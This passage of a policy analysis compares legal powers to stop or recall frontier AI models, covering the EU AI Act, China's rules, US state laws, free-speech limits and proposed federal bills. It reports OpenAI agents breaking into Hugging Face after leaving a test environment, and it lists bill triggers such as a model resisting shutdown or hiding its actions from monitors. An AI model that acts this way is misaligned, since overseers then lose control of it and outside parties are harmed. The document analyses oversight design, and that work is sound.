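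Nobody can tell whether either hold prevented an attack, because an attacker who gave up or switched to another model would leave no trace. The harm done by the holds is just as hard to measure, though it is easier to see because Fable's users included people who defend computer networks. Some European politicians called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason to build their own AI. If other countries turn to models that American officials can't restrict, the directive will have made later holds less effective.

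### Speed and expertise

The government blocked Fable faster than any regulator described in earlier sections probably would have. The directive came three days after the launch, and Anthropic complied that evening. Lifting the directive took six times as long, partly because Anthropic had to build the new classifier and negotiate over future models. The government had also tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it had a chance to raise general concerns before hundreds of millions of people had access.

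Lutnick could act quickly in large part because he did not have to hold a hearing or publish his evidence. An emergency power can still include a hearing. Under Cambridge's rule, for example, a laboratory can be closed first and the hearing held afterwards. A hearing within a week of the June directive would not have delayed the shutdown, and it might have revealed Anthropic's test results sooner.

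The government had the expertise to judge the danger, but there is little evidence that it used that expertise before acting. The Cato Institute notes that nobody has reported an expert-led evaluation behind the directive. The known evidence came from another company, and Anthropic reports that CAISI later viewed the safeguards favourably. Officials may have had classified evidence that supported the directive, but based on the public evidence, the decision looks like a response to a single alarming demonstration.

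Administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The NSA may be better than CAISI at judging hacking ability, and its classified tests could be excellent. But its findings will rarely be public, so researchers can't check them as they checked the FDA's approvals.

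### Legitimacy and capture

The president has a better claim to input legitimacy than a company does, because Americans elected him. Congress also passed the export law that Lutnick used, though not with chatbots in mind. The government's case was much weaker on procedure. Anthropic did not know what standard its model had failed or what would get it restored, and it had no obvious way to appeal. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria and the basis for the action against Anthropic. Business leaders had similar complaints. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

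The secrecy also favours large companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or who is on the list of trusted partners. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a developer that was not at the August meeting might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Their exclusion matters less while the framework exempts their models, but it would put them at a disadvantage if the exemption ended. Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will seek this kind of advantage, but there is no evidence that they asked for the secrecy, and some had called for clearer rules.

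Companies could also use such a system against one another. The June directive began with a report from Amazon, which develops its own models but also sells access to Claude. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, and researchers should report dangerous flaws. But if a single report can get a competitor's product recalled without a hearing, companies will have a reason to look for flaws in each other's models and report them to officials first. A published scale for judging jailbreaks, like the one Anthropic and its partners are drafting, would make this misuse harder.

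The government may also have had political motives. Anthropic and the Defense Department had been fighting since February over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the department, received a request in June rather than an order like Anthropic's.

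The difference could have an innocent explanation. Fable was already public when Amazon's report reached the government, too late to ask for a limited launch. In May, the White House was working on guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the designation, which doesn't fit a simple plan to punish the company. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later also suggests officials were worried about the whole class of models. But one order and one request are too few to rule out retaliation. A better comparison would be how officials respond to a similar flaw found in a public model from a company the president likes.

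## Powers to stop a release in laws now in force

Lutnick relied on an export law because Congress has not passed a statute on who may stop an AI model. The European Union has one, and China has rules with a similar effect. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, but those laws let the developer decide whether to release a model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before launch. A company must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it must assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the company, "where necessary and appropriate", to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while a recall also takes it away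 from people who already have it.

The Act calls all of these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of sales, for refusing one. If a quarter of a company's sales were in Europe, keeping its models off the European market would cost it more than the maximum fine after about six weeks. The company might therefore be tempted to refuse and pay the fine, though the Commission could probably fine it again for continuing to refuse.

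The European Commission normally takes several steps before it stops a release. Its AI Office, which deals with these models, starts with informal talks, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks aren't enough, the office can demand documents, but the demand must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the Commission's *Article 91*.

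The AI Office can also test the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the documents leave doubt about whether the company is complying, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. At any stage it may open a "structured dialogue". If the company then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its commitments binding and close the case. Anthropic's June deal with the Commerce Department took a similar form, but companies can read the European procedure in advance.

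Article 93 requires an evaluation and a "serious and substantiated concern" only before the Commission asks a company to reduce a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so in an emergency the Commission could arguably go straight to a recall if it could show that the recall was necessary.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers get the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. That regulation requires an authority to give its reasons and normally to allow the developer at least ten working days to reply before acting. If the danger is urgent, the authority can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force in the meantime unless the judges suspend it.

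The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Shortly before, the EU amended the Act in a package known as the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The package did not change Article 93. The official text of 27 July 2026 marks every amended passage, and none are in that article.

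### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal demands for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered security, safety and copyright. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

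Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face in July. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient. So three months after the break-in, the Office was still gathering information. By early December the Commission had not announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model.

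The incidents may also fall outside the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who say this exemption covers what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the open question as whether the Act applies to models that escape a test. The Commission could argue that the exemption protects only tests a company keeps contained, and that a break-in at another company is no longer research. If the lawyers are right, the strongest blocking power in any democratic statute starts only when a model reaches the market. It would miss dangerous internal use and come too late for published weights.

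The Commission, which includes the AI Office, also lacks the independence of a central bank. The commissioners who would approve a recall also handle trade with the United States, where most of the affected companies are based, so recalling an American model would be a diplomatic decision as well as a technical one.

### China's filing system

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China's registration rules became a system of approval. In 2022 the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, which they could do shortly after launch. In 2023 it required generative AI services open to the public to pass a security assessment and register before deployment. Officials then began withholding registration until they were satisfied with a model, so what is formally a filing requirement now works as a licence.

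The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, looks at political content as well as safety. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard turned this into a test in which assessors ask a model at least 1,000 sample questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The list of unacceptable content begins with breaches of those values. The standard also lists questions that a model should refuse and questions that it should answer, the latter so that a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

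Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and is arguing against government vetting in the United States, so he has a reason to present China as a warning. His account of how a filing requirement became an approval requirement is still useful, because officials made the change without a legislative vote, just by no longer accepting files. The Chinese case is weaker evidence for countries where a company can take the regulator to court and newspapers can report the result. China's regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted but not of those it has turned away, and a company whose file is left pending may have no formal refusal to contest.

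China's rules apply to services for the Chinese public. A company can use a model internally without filing, and it is less clear whether the rules cover a developer that only publishes weights. The rules therefore control what chatbots say to Chinese users more tightly than they control internal use and the release of weights, the forms of deployment that worry people most about frontier models.

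### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws cover any developer whose models are available to people in those states, which includes nearly every major developer in the world.

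None of the three laws lets the state stop a release because a model is dangerous. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) seems to come closest. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what the model can do. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

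The act mainly adds a yearly audit, starting in 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. The law firm Akerman observes that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a company follows its own framework. It compares the Illinois approach to securities law, in which the state makes companies disclose facts and leaves the judgement to others. The auditor has no authority over a model's launch, and although it could find that a company ignored its own rules when launching, it would usually do so months later.

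The laws give companies' voluntary promises some legal force. Starting in 2028, the Illinois attorney general could sue OpenAI for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation, if it released a High-capability model without the safeguards its framework promises. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes, so the fine alone would not deter a company of that size, though the publicity of a lawsuit might. The laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because they would then have fewer promises they could be sued for breaking.

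Illinois also forbids its cities to regulate frontier models, a power the act reserves exclusively to the state. No city council there could block a model the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some recombinant DNA research in 1976. City-by-city regulation of a product sold everywhere would be impractical, but the clause removes one of the few ways ordinary citizens have held up a technology.

Illinois pays more attention to internal use than the EU does. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The agency will keep these summaries confidential. It can pass incident reports to other authorities, but it can't order a company to stop.

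### The ban that two states dropped

Two earlier bills would have gone further. One was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have barred a developer from making a large model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider how people used them.

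New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewritten law omits the ban and sets fines at a tenth of the original amounts.

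Under the ban, a developer would have decided first, at its own risk, whether to release a model, and a court could then have blocked the release. This avoids the queues of a licensing office and its openness to political pressure. Judges already apply the "unreasonable" standard when they decide whether someone was negligent, and the standard can become stricter as testing improves, without a new law.

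Developers, however, fairly objected that they couldn't have known in advance which risks a judge would find unreasonable, and a cautious company might have held back a useful model to be safe. Timing would also have been a problem, because an attorney general who learned of a model on launch day would have needed evidence, experts and a hearing before the weights spread. Judges can issue a temporary order within days or even hours, but only if somebody files a case.

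### The United Kingdom, and the powers compared

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before and after release. It has strong technical staff but no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a launch or order a withdrawal. It works by agreement with developers, as CAISI does, and a company can decline to take part or ignore its findings.

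| Law or body | Power over a release | When it applies | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Mainly once a model is on the market | A reply to the Commission, then the EU courts |
| China's 2023 measures | The regulator can withhold the registration a public service needs | Before launch | A delay may leave no formal refusal to contest |
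| California SB 53 | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | After a violation | Defence in court |
| New York RAISE Act | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | After a violation | Defence in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | None on safety grounds; same fines as New York | Company details before deployment, audits from 2028 | A hearing on filing penalties, otherwise court |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Tests by agreement | The company can decline |

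Only China checks models before the public can use them, and only the EU combines a power to block releases with a published procedure and a right of appeal. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has no statute that provides for either.

### Whether a model is speech

An American law that let officials block models would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) examine how such a challenge might go in *Governing AI R&D*. They work for organisations concerned with AI risk and think the public interest favours restricting dangerous models, but they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI strong free-speech protection.

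The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not model weights. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him on source code, which programmers read, but distinguished it from code that only a machine reads. Weights are more like the second kind, since they are long lists of numbers that people don't use to communicate ideas. The ruling never became binding, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

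A model's output is probably protected as the user's speech rather than the model's. Listeners also have rights, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda even though its authors had no constitutional rights of their own. Blocking a chatbot could therefore affect its users' freedom of speech even if the weights have no protection.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

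A "prior restraint" stops speech before it happens, and American courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. They apply the strictest test to direct bans on publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. Courts would apply this test to the classification of AI research, and Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger could meet it.

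They think a licensing scheme for releases has a better chance in court, because courts treat it as an administrative restraint and allow it if it has four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If the White House's 2026 reviews were compulsory, their secret criteria would fail the requirement for clear standards.

The fourth safeguard conflicts with approval regulation, which usually puts the burden of proof on the company. If a court regarded a model's release as speech, an AI authority would have to prove that the release was dangerous, and would lose whenever the tests were unclear.

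The safeguards may not be necessary if a rule is "content-neutral", meaning it doesn't depend on what the speech says. Courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does, including export controls on a program that simulates nuclear reactors. Testing whether a model breaks into computers on its own looks like a rule about conduct, but testing whether it will write out instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content. The government would have to show that such a rule is narrow and serves a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think preventing biological weapons would count as a compelling interest, by analogy with a 2010 decision that let Congress ban training for terrorist groups. They are less sure about preventing loss of control, a risk some judges may find too abstract.

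Opponents of licensing argue that conduct can't be separated from speech in this way. Almost everything a language model does starts as text, so a test of its behaviour is also a test of what it writes. Changing a model to pass the test can also alter its other answers. Mark and Scher themselves cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them malicious on unrelated subjects, and evidence that safety training can worsen political bias. They reply that the purpose is to prevent catastrophe and that developers can learn to limit the side effects. This reply addresses the charge of deliberate censorship better than the complaint of a user who can no longer get a lawful answer. China's tests show that one procedure can screen for both weapons and political opinions.

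The legal scholar Peter Salib, whom Mark and Scher cite, argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI outputs as speech. If courts agree, Congress could put the burden of proof on developers.

### Clear authority from Congress

Even a scheme that respected free speech would need a legal basis. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency can't make a decision of vast economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clause in the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Licensing every frontier model under an old law would raise the same objection, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

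A defender of the executive could answer that courts defer more to presidents on national security, and that Congress wrote the export laws broadly so that officials could deal with technologies nobody had foreseen. That argument is stronger for an order blocking one model on evidence of a specific danger than for a permanent clearance system, though no court has ruled on either.

A new statute would bring its own delays, because American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, which often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher warn that this procedure may be too slow for AI. They see little risk from the constitutional right to due process, but advise Congress to say exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. The timing matters because the government generally owes people a hearing before taking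 away something they are entitled to. If the entitlement begins only with approval, an agency could refuse a new model more easily than recall one it had already approved.

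## Proposed designs for a blocking authority

OpenAI and Anthropic each told Congress in June 2026 what a new statute should contain, and members of Congress published competing bills over the following months. Most of these proposals would have someone outside the company test the most capable models, but they differ on what should happen when a model fails.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would make CAISI a permanent agency with more money and staff. Once CAISI was ready, developers would need its evaluation before releasing their most capable models to the public. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even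 for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) objects that this rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead. She accepts that the design avoids making one government office the censor of every model, but points out that it removes the only hard stop.

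Publishing CAISI's advice would still put some pressure on companies. A company that launched a model against the advice could lose cautious customers, and lawyers for people harmed by the model would quote the advice in court. OpenAI also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have had no recognised safety evaluation, though its text doesn't say that a model must have passed the evaluation.

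The compulsory evaluation applies only to public releases. For powerful models that only staff use, OpenAI proposes periodic checks by CAISI-certified assessors. They would report to CAISI, which could inform policymakers but could not order the company to stop.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and resources. Khan worries that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI has working tests to replace them.

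### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework (2026) two days before the government ordered the company to cut off foreign users. The framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish test results with each major release and a wider risk report at least every six months. They would also hire an independent evaluator to read the unredacted documents and publish a review.

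A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found that the models, as deployed with their safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm

The agency could seek fines or bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says this power goes beyond both current law and the proposals then before Congress.

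Anthropic lists several ways to prevent abuse of the blocking authority and leaves lawmakers to choose among them. Under one, the agency would have to ask a court for every remedy, with temporary restrictions available in an emergency. Under another, the agency could act only on the four grounds, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly.

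Confining the agency to four grounds would make it harder for one company's report to get a rival's model shut down, but it would also stop the agency from acting on its own evidence. If intelligence officers learned that a hostile group had found a way around safeguards the evaluator had approved, the agency could block the model only indirectly, by arguing, perhaps correctly, that the evaluator had lacked time or access.

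Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. The framework uses "deploy" for both internal use and public release, so a ban on deployment could arguably apply to a model that only staff use, though the framework never states this directly.

### One model under both plans

Suppose a large developer plans to launch a model as an online service on day 30. Its staff already use the model, which can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen if its safeguards fail. OpenAI's plan doesn't say how many days CAISI would have for its evaluation, so this example allows 30. The example also assumes that Congress has adopted Anthropic's four-ground limit and court enforcement, and that an emergency restriction lapses after 14 days unless a judge upholds it.

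| Day | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CAISI receives the model | The independent evaluator receives the model |
| 18 | CAISI gets past the safeguards and tells the developer | The evaluator gets past the safeguards and tells the developer |
| 25 | The developer adds a filter, and CAISI begins to retest | The developer adds a filter, and the evaluator begins to retest |
| 30 | CAISI misses its deadline, and the developer launches | The developer launches |
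| 34 | CAISI finds that the filter fails and recommends withdrawal | The evaluator publishes the same finding |
| 35 | The developer publishes the finding and decides what to do | The agency files a lawsuit and restricts access |
| 49 | The developer can still keep the model online | The restriction ends unless a judge has upheld it |

The public gets the model on the same day under both plans. It goes offline five days later under Anthropic's plan, but under OpenAI's it stays online for as long as the developer disagrees with CAISI.

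If CAISI had finished on day 28 instead, the developer could still have launched on day 30. Under Anthropic's plan, an early finding should lead to a block before launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published with the framework that the release of models that fail should be "blocked or reversed". But the fourth ground refers to models "as deployed", so a developer's lawyers could argue that the agency could not act before launch day. Congress could fix this by extending the fourth ground to models that the developer plans to deploy.

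Neither plan would work if the developer put the weights online on day 30, because the finding would arrive four days too late. A law that covered open-weight models would need to forbid publication until the retest was complete.

### Whether the plans protect large companies

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan similarly criticises OpenAI's plan, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. She also worries that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it evaluates. Even a neutral law could then favour the industry, because the industry would have helped decide what counts as dangerous.

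One reply is that both plans apply only to the largest developers or most capable models. A start-up below the thresholds in Anthropic's plan would have no obligations under it. The burden relative to revenue would be greatest for companies just above the thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Still, $20 million is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

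The big developers would also be the first to face a block, so Anthropic's plan is harder to see as pure self-interest. This defence is weaker for OpenAI's plan, because OpenAI would keep the final decision over its own models and be exempt from state laws on the same risks. Neither plan is law, so nobody can measure their effects on competition.

Exempting small companies also creates a safety risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may be needed later. Until then, a small company could publish the weights of a dangerous model without being covered by the framework.

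### Emergency shutdown orders

Two bills that members of the House introduced in July 2026 would let a cabinet member stop a model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage would also count.

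The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, and the department would have five days to reply. If the department didn't reply, the order would stand. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

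The department could not use this power to stop a dangerous model's first release, because the power begins only after an incident. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that this exception covered the break-in. The department could answer that the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

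According to an article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, a compulsory off switch makes AI systems less dependable. The article compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a government back door, in which researchers found a serious flaw. It acknowledges that the comparison is loose. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off, and OpenAI has built a central control to halt its training jobs. The risk would increase if the department's rules required a new remote connection that attackers could use, but the bill leaves control of the switch to the company.

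The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has a more detailed procedure and a broader reach. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The order could also cover later models the company trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs.

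If there was no time to hear the company first, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the application. The secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on current facts.

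Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when officials gave it only verbal evidence. But a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A provisional order could therefore block a model for more than six weeks, longer than Fable 5's 18-day shutdown, before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough.

The secretary would also make the final decision within the government. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary must consult but may overrule. To prevent improvised blocks, the bill makes this procedure the only one that any federal official, including the president, may use against an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to get around that restriction by issuing an order under export law and citing a different reason, such as foreign policy.

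| Design | Who can stop a model | Finding required | Duration | Review | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | The developer | None | The developer decides | None | Periodic checks only |
| Anthropic's plan | An agency, possibly only through a court | One of four grounds | Until the developer corrects the problem | Fast court review | Risk reports, but unclear power to block |
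| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A listed incident | No stated limit | The department, then an appeals court | Not if only staff use the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 at a time | A hearing, then a court | Yes |

### Private verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, in early June. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to use licensed private companies called independent verification organisations. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the draft, these verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The July bill kept the verifiers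 but required them to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. That change speeds up a block and makes it easier for politicians to influence.

Supporters see private verifiers as a way to keep up with the technology. The Washington Examiner article argues that the government can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because the right tests don't exist yet. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Several verifiers could try different methods, and the government could withdraw a verifier's licence when its method became obsolete.

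Khan doubts that a private market for outside assessors is necessary. Such assessors are useful when the government can't do all the work itself, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner, use classified evidence and take no money from the companies. The small market also worsens the conflict of interest, since an assessor that offended one developer would lose about a fifth of its potential clients. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate assessors and assign good ones at random, with pooled funding to pay for their work.

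The July bill relies mainly on licensing to hold verifiers accountable. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer about the problem and been ignored. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue the verifier for carelessness, only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. This much protection removes a strong reason to be thorough, although some protection is understandable because few firms would take the job if one missed danger could bankrupt them.

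### Approval before release

Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, that neither of Obernolte and Trahan's drafts includes the basic step of requiring someone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. He wants compulsory vetting by CAISI or private verifiers, with models that fail kept off the market. His answer to critics who fear giving the government a veto over releases is that it already has one and uses it without clear rules.

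Sexton also wants every decision to block or release a model to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. An expiry date would force officials to look at new evidence, but they could keep extending a block without reaching a conclusion, as Switzerland has done five times with its ban on genetically modified crops. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic reviews and asks for at least $100 million a year.

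An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a new testing programme at the Department of Energy. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The department would propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which would decide later what should happen to a model that did badly in the tests.

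Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, proposed in late 2026, would require approval before any advanced model's release, based on work by independent verifiers, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In an earlier piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

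The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as public use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a company's models improved, or require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No other American proposal described here gives an official as much control before a product exists.

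The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If developers replaced their best models every three months, they would go through six generations in that time.

### The case against pre-approval

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro rejects the comparison with medicines. He compares models to software or publishing and would punish harm after it occurs. He expects federal reviewers to work far more slowly than developers, and firms to start competing for officials' favour. As an example, he imagines Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department if the government could have held up all of the company's models.

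Castro adds that blocking American models would leave foreign ones online, and that determined attackers would switch to them, as criminals can move to foreign encryption services, while American companies bore the cost. He thinks the deeper problem is insecure software, which criminals were exploiting long before advanced AI. He would rather give CAISI more money to test models by agreement, develop safeguards against particular dangers and repair vulnerable systems.

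The events of June strongly support his argument about politics, although he treats voluntary testing as a safer alternative and the government restricted Fable anyway. The argument about foreign models is weaker when a delay gives defenders time to fix the software flaws a new model can find. It is stronger for biological attacks, because the defences Anthropic recommends, such as surveillance and stockpiles, take years to build.

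Castro's preference for punishing harm afterwards depends on liability law. OpenAI also wants developers to remain liable for severe harm, without a blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. Khan calls this principle the least developed part of OpenAI's plan because it doesn't specify how careful a company must be or who may sue. It also doesn't specify whether following the rules would count as evidence of care. Without these details, developers can't predict their liability for a reckless launch.

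The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. A company in Hugging Face's position could then presumably sue over a break-in. That would give developers a strong reason to contain their agents, since the damage from a single break-in is usually small enough for them to pay. Developers could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, but for harms they can pay for, liability has the advantage of leaving the release decision with the people who know the model best.

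### Prospects in Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI systems (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still showed the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Committees had approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) found that none had reached a vote of the full House (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

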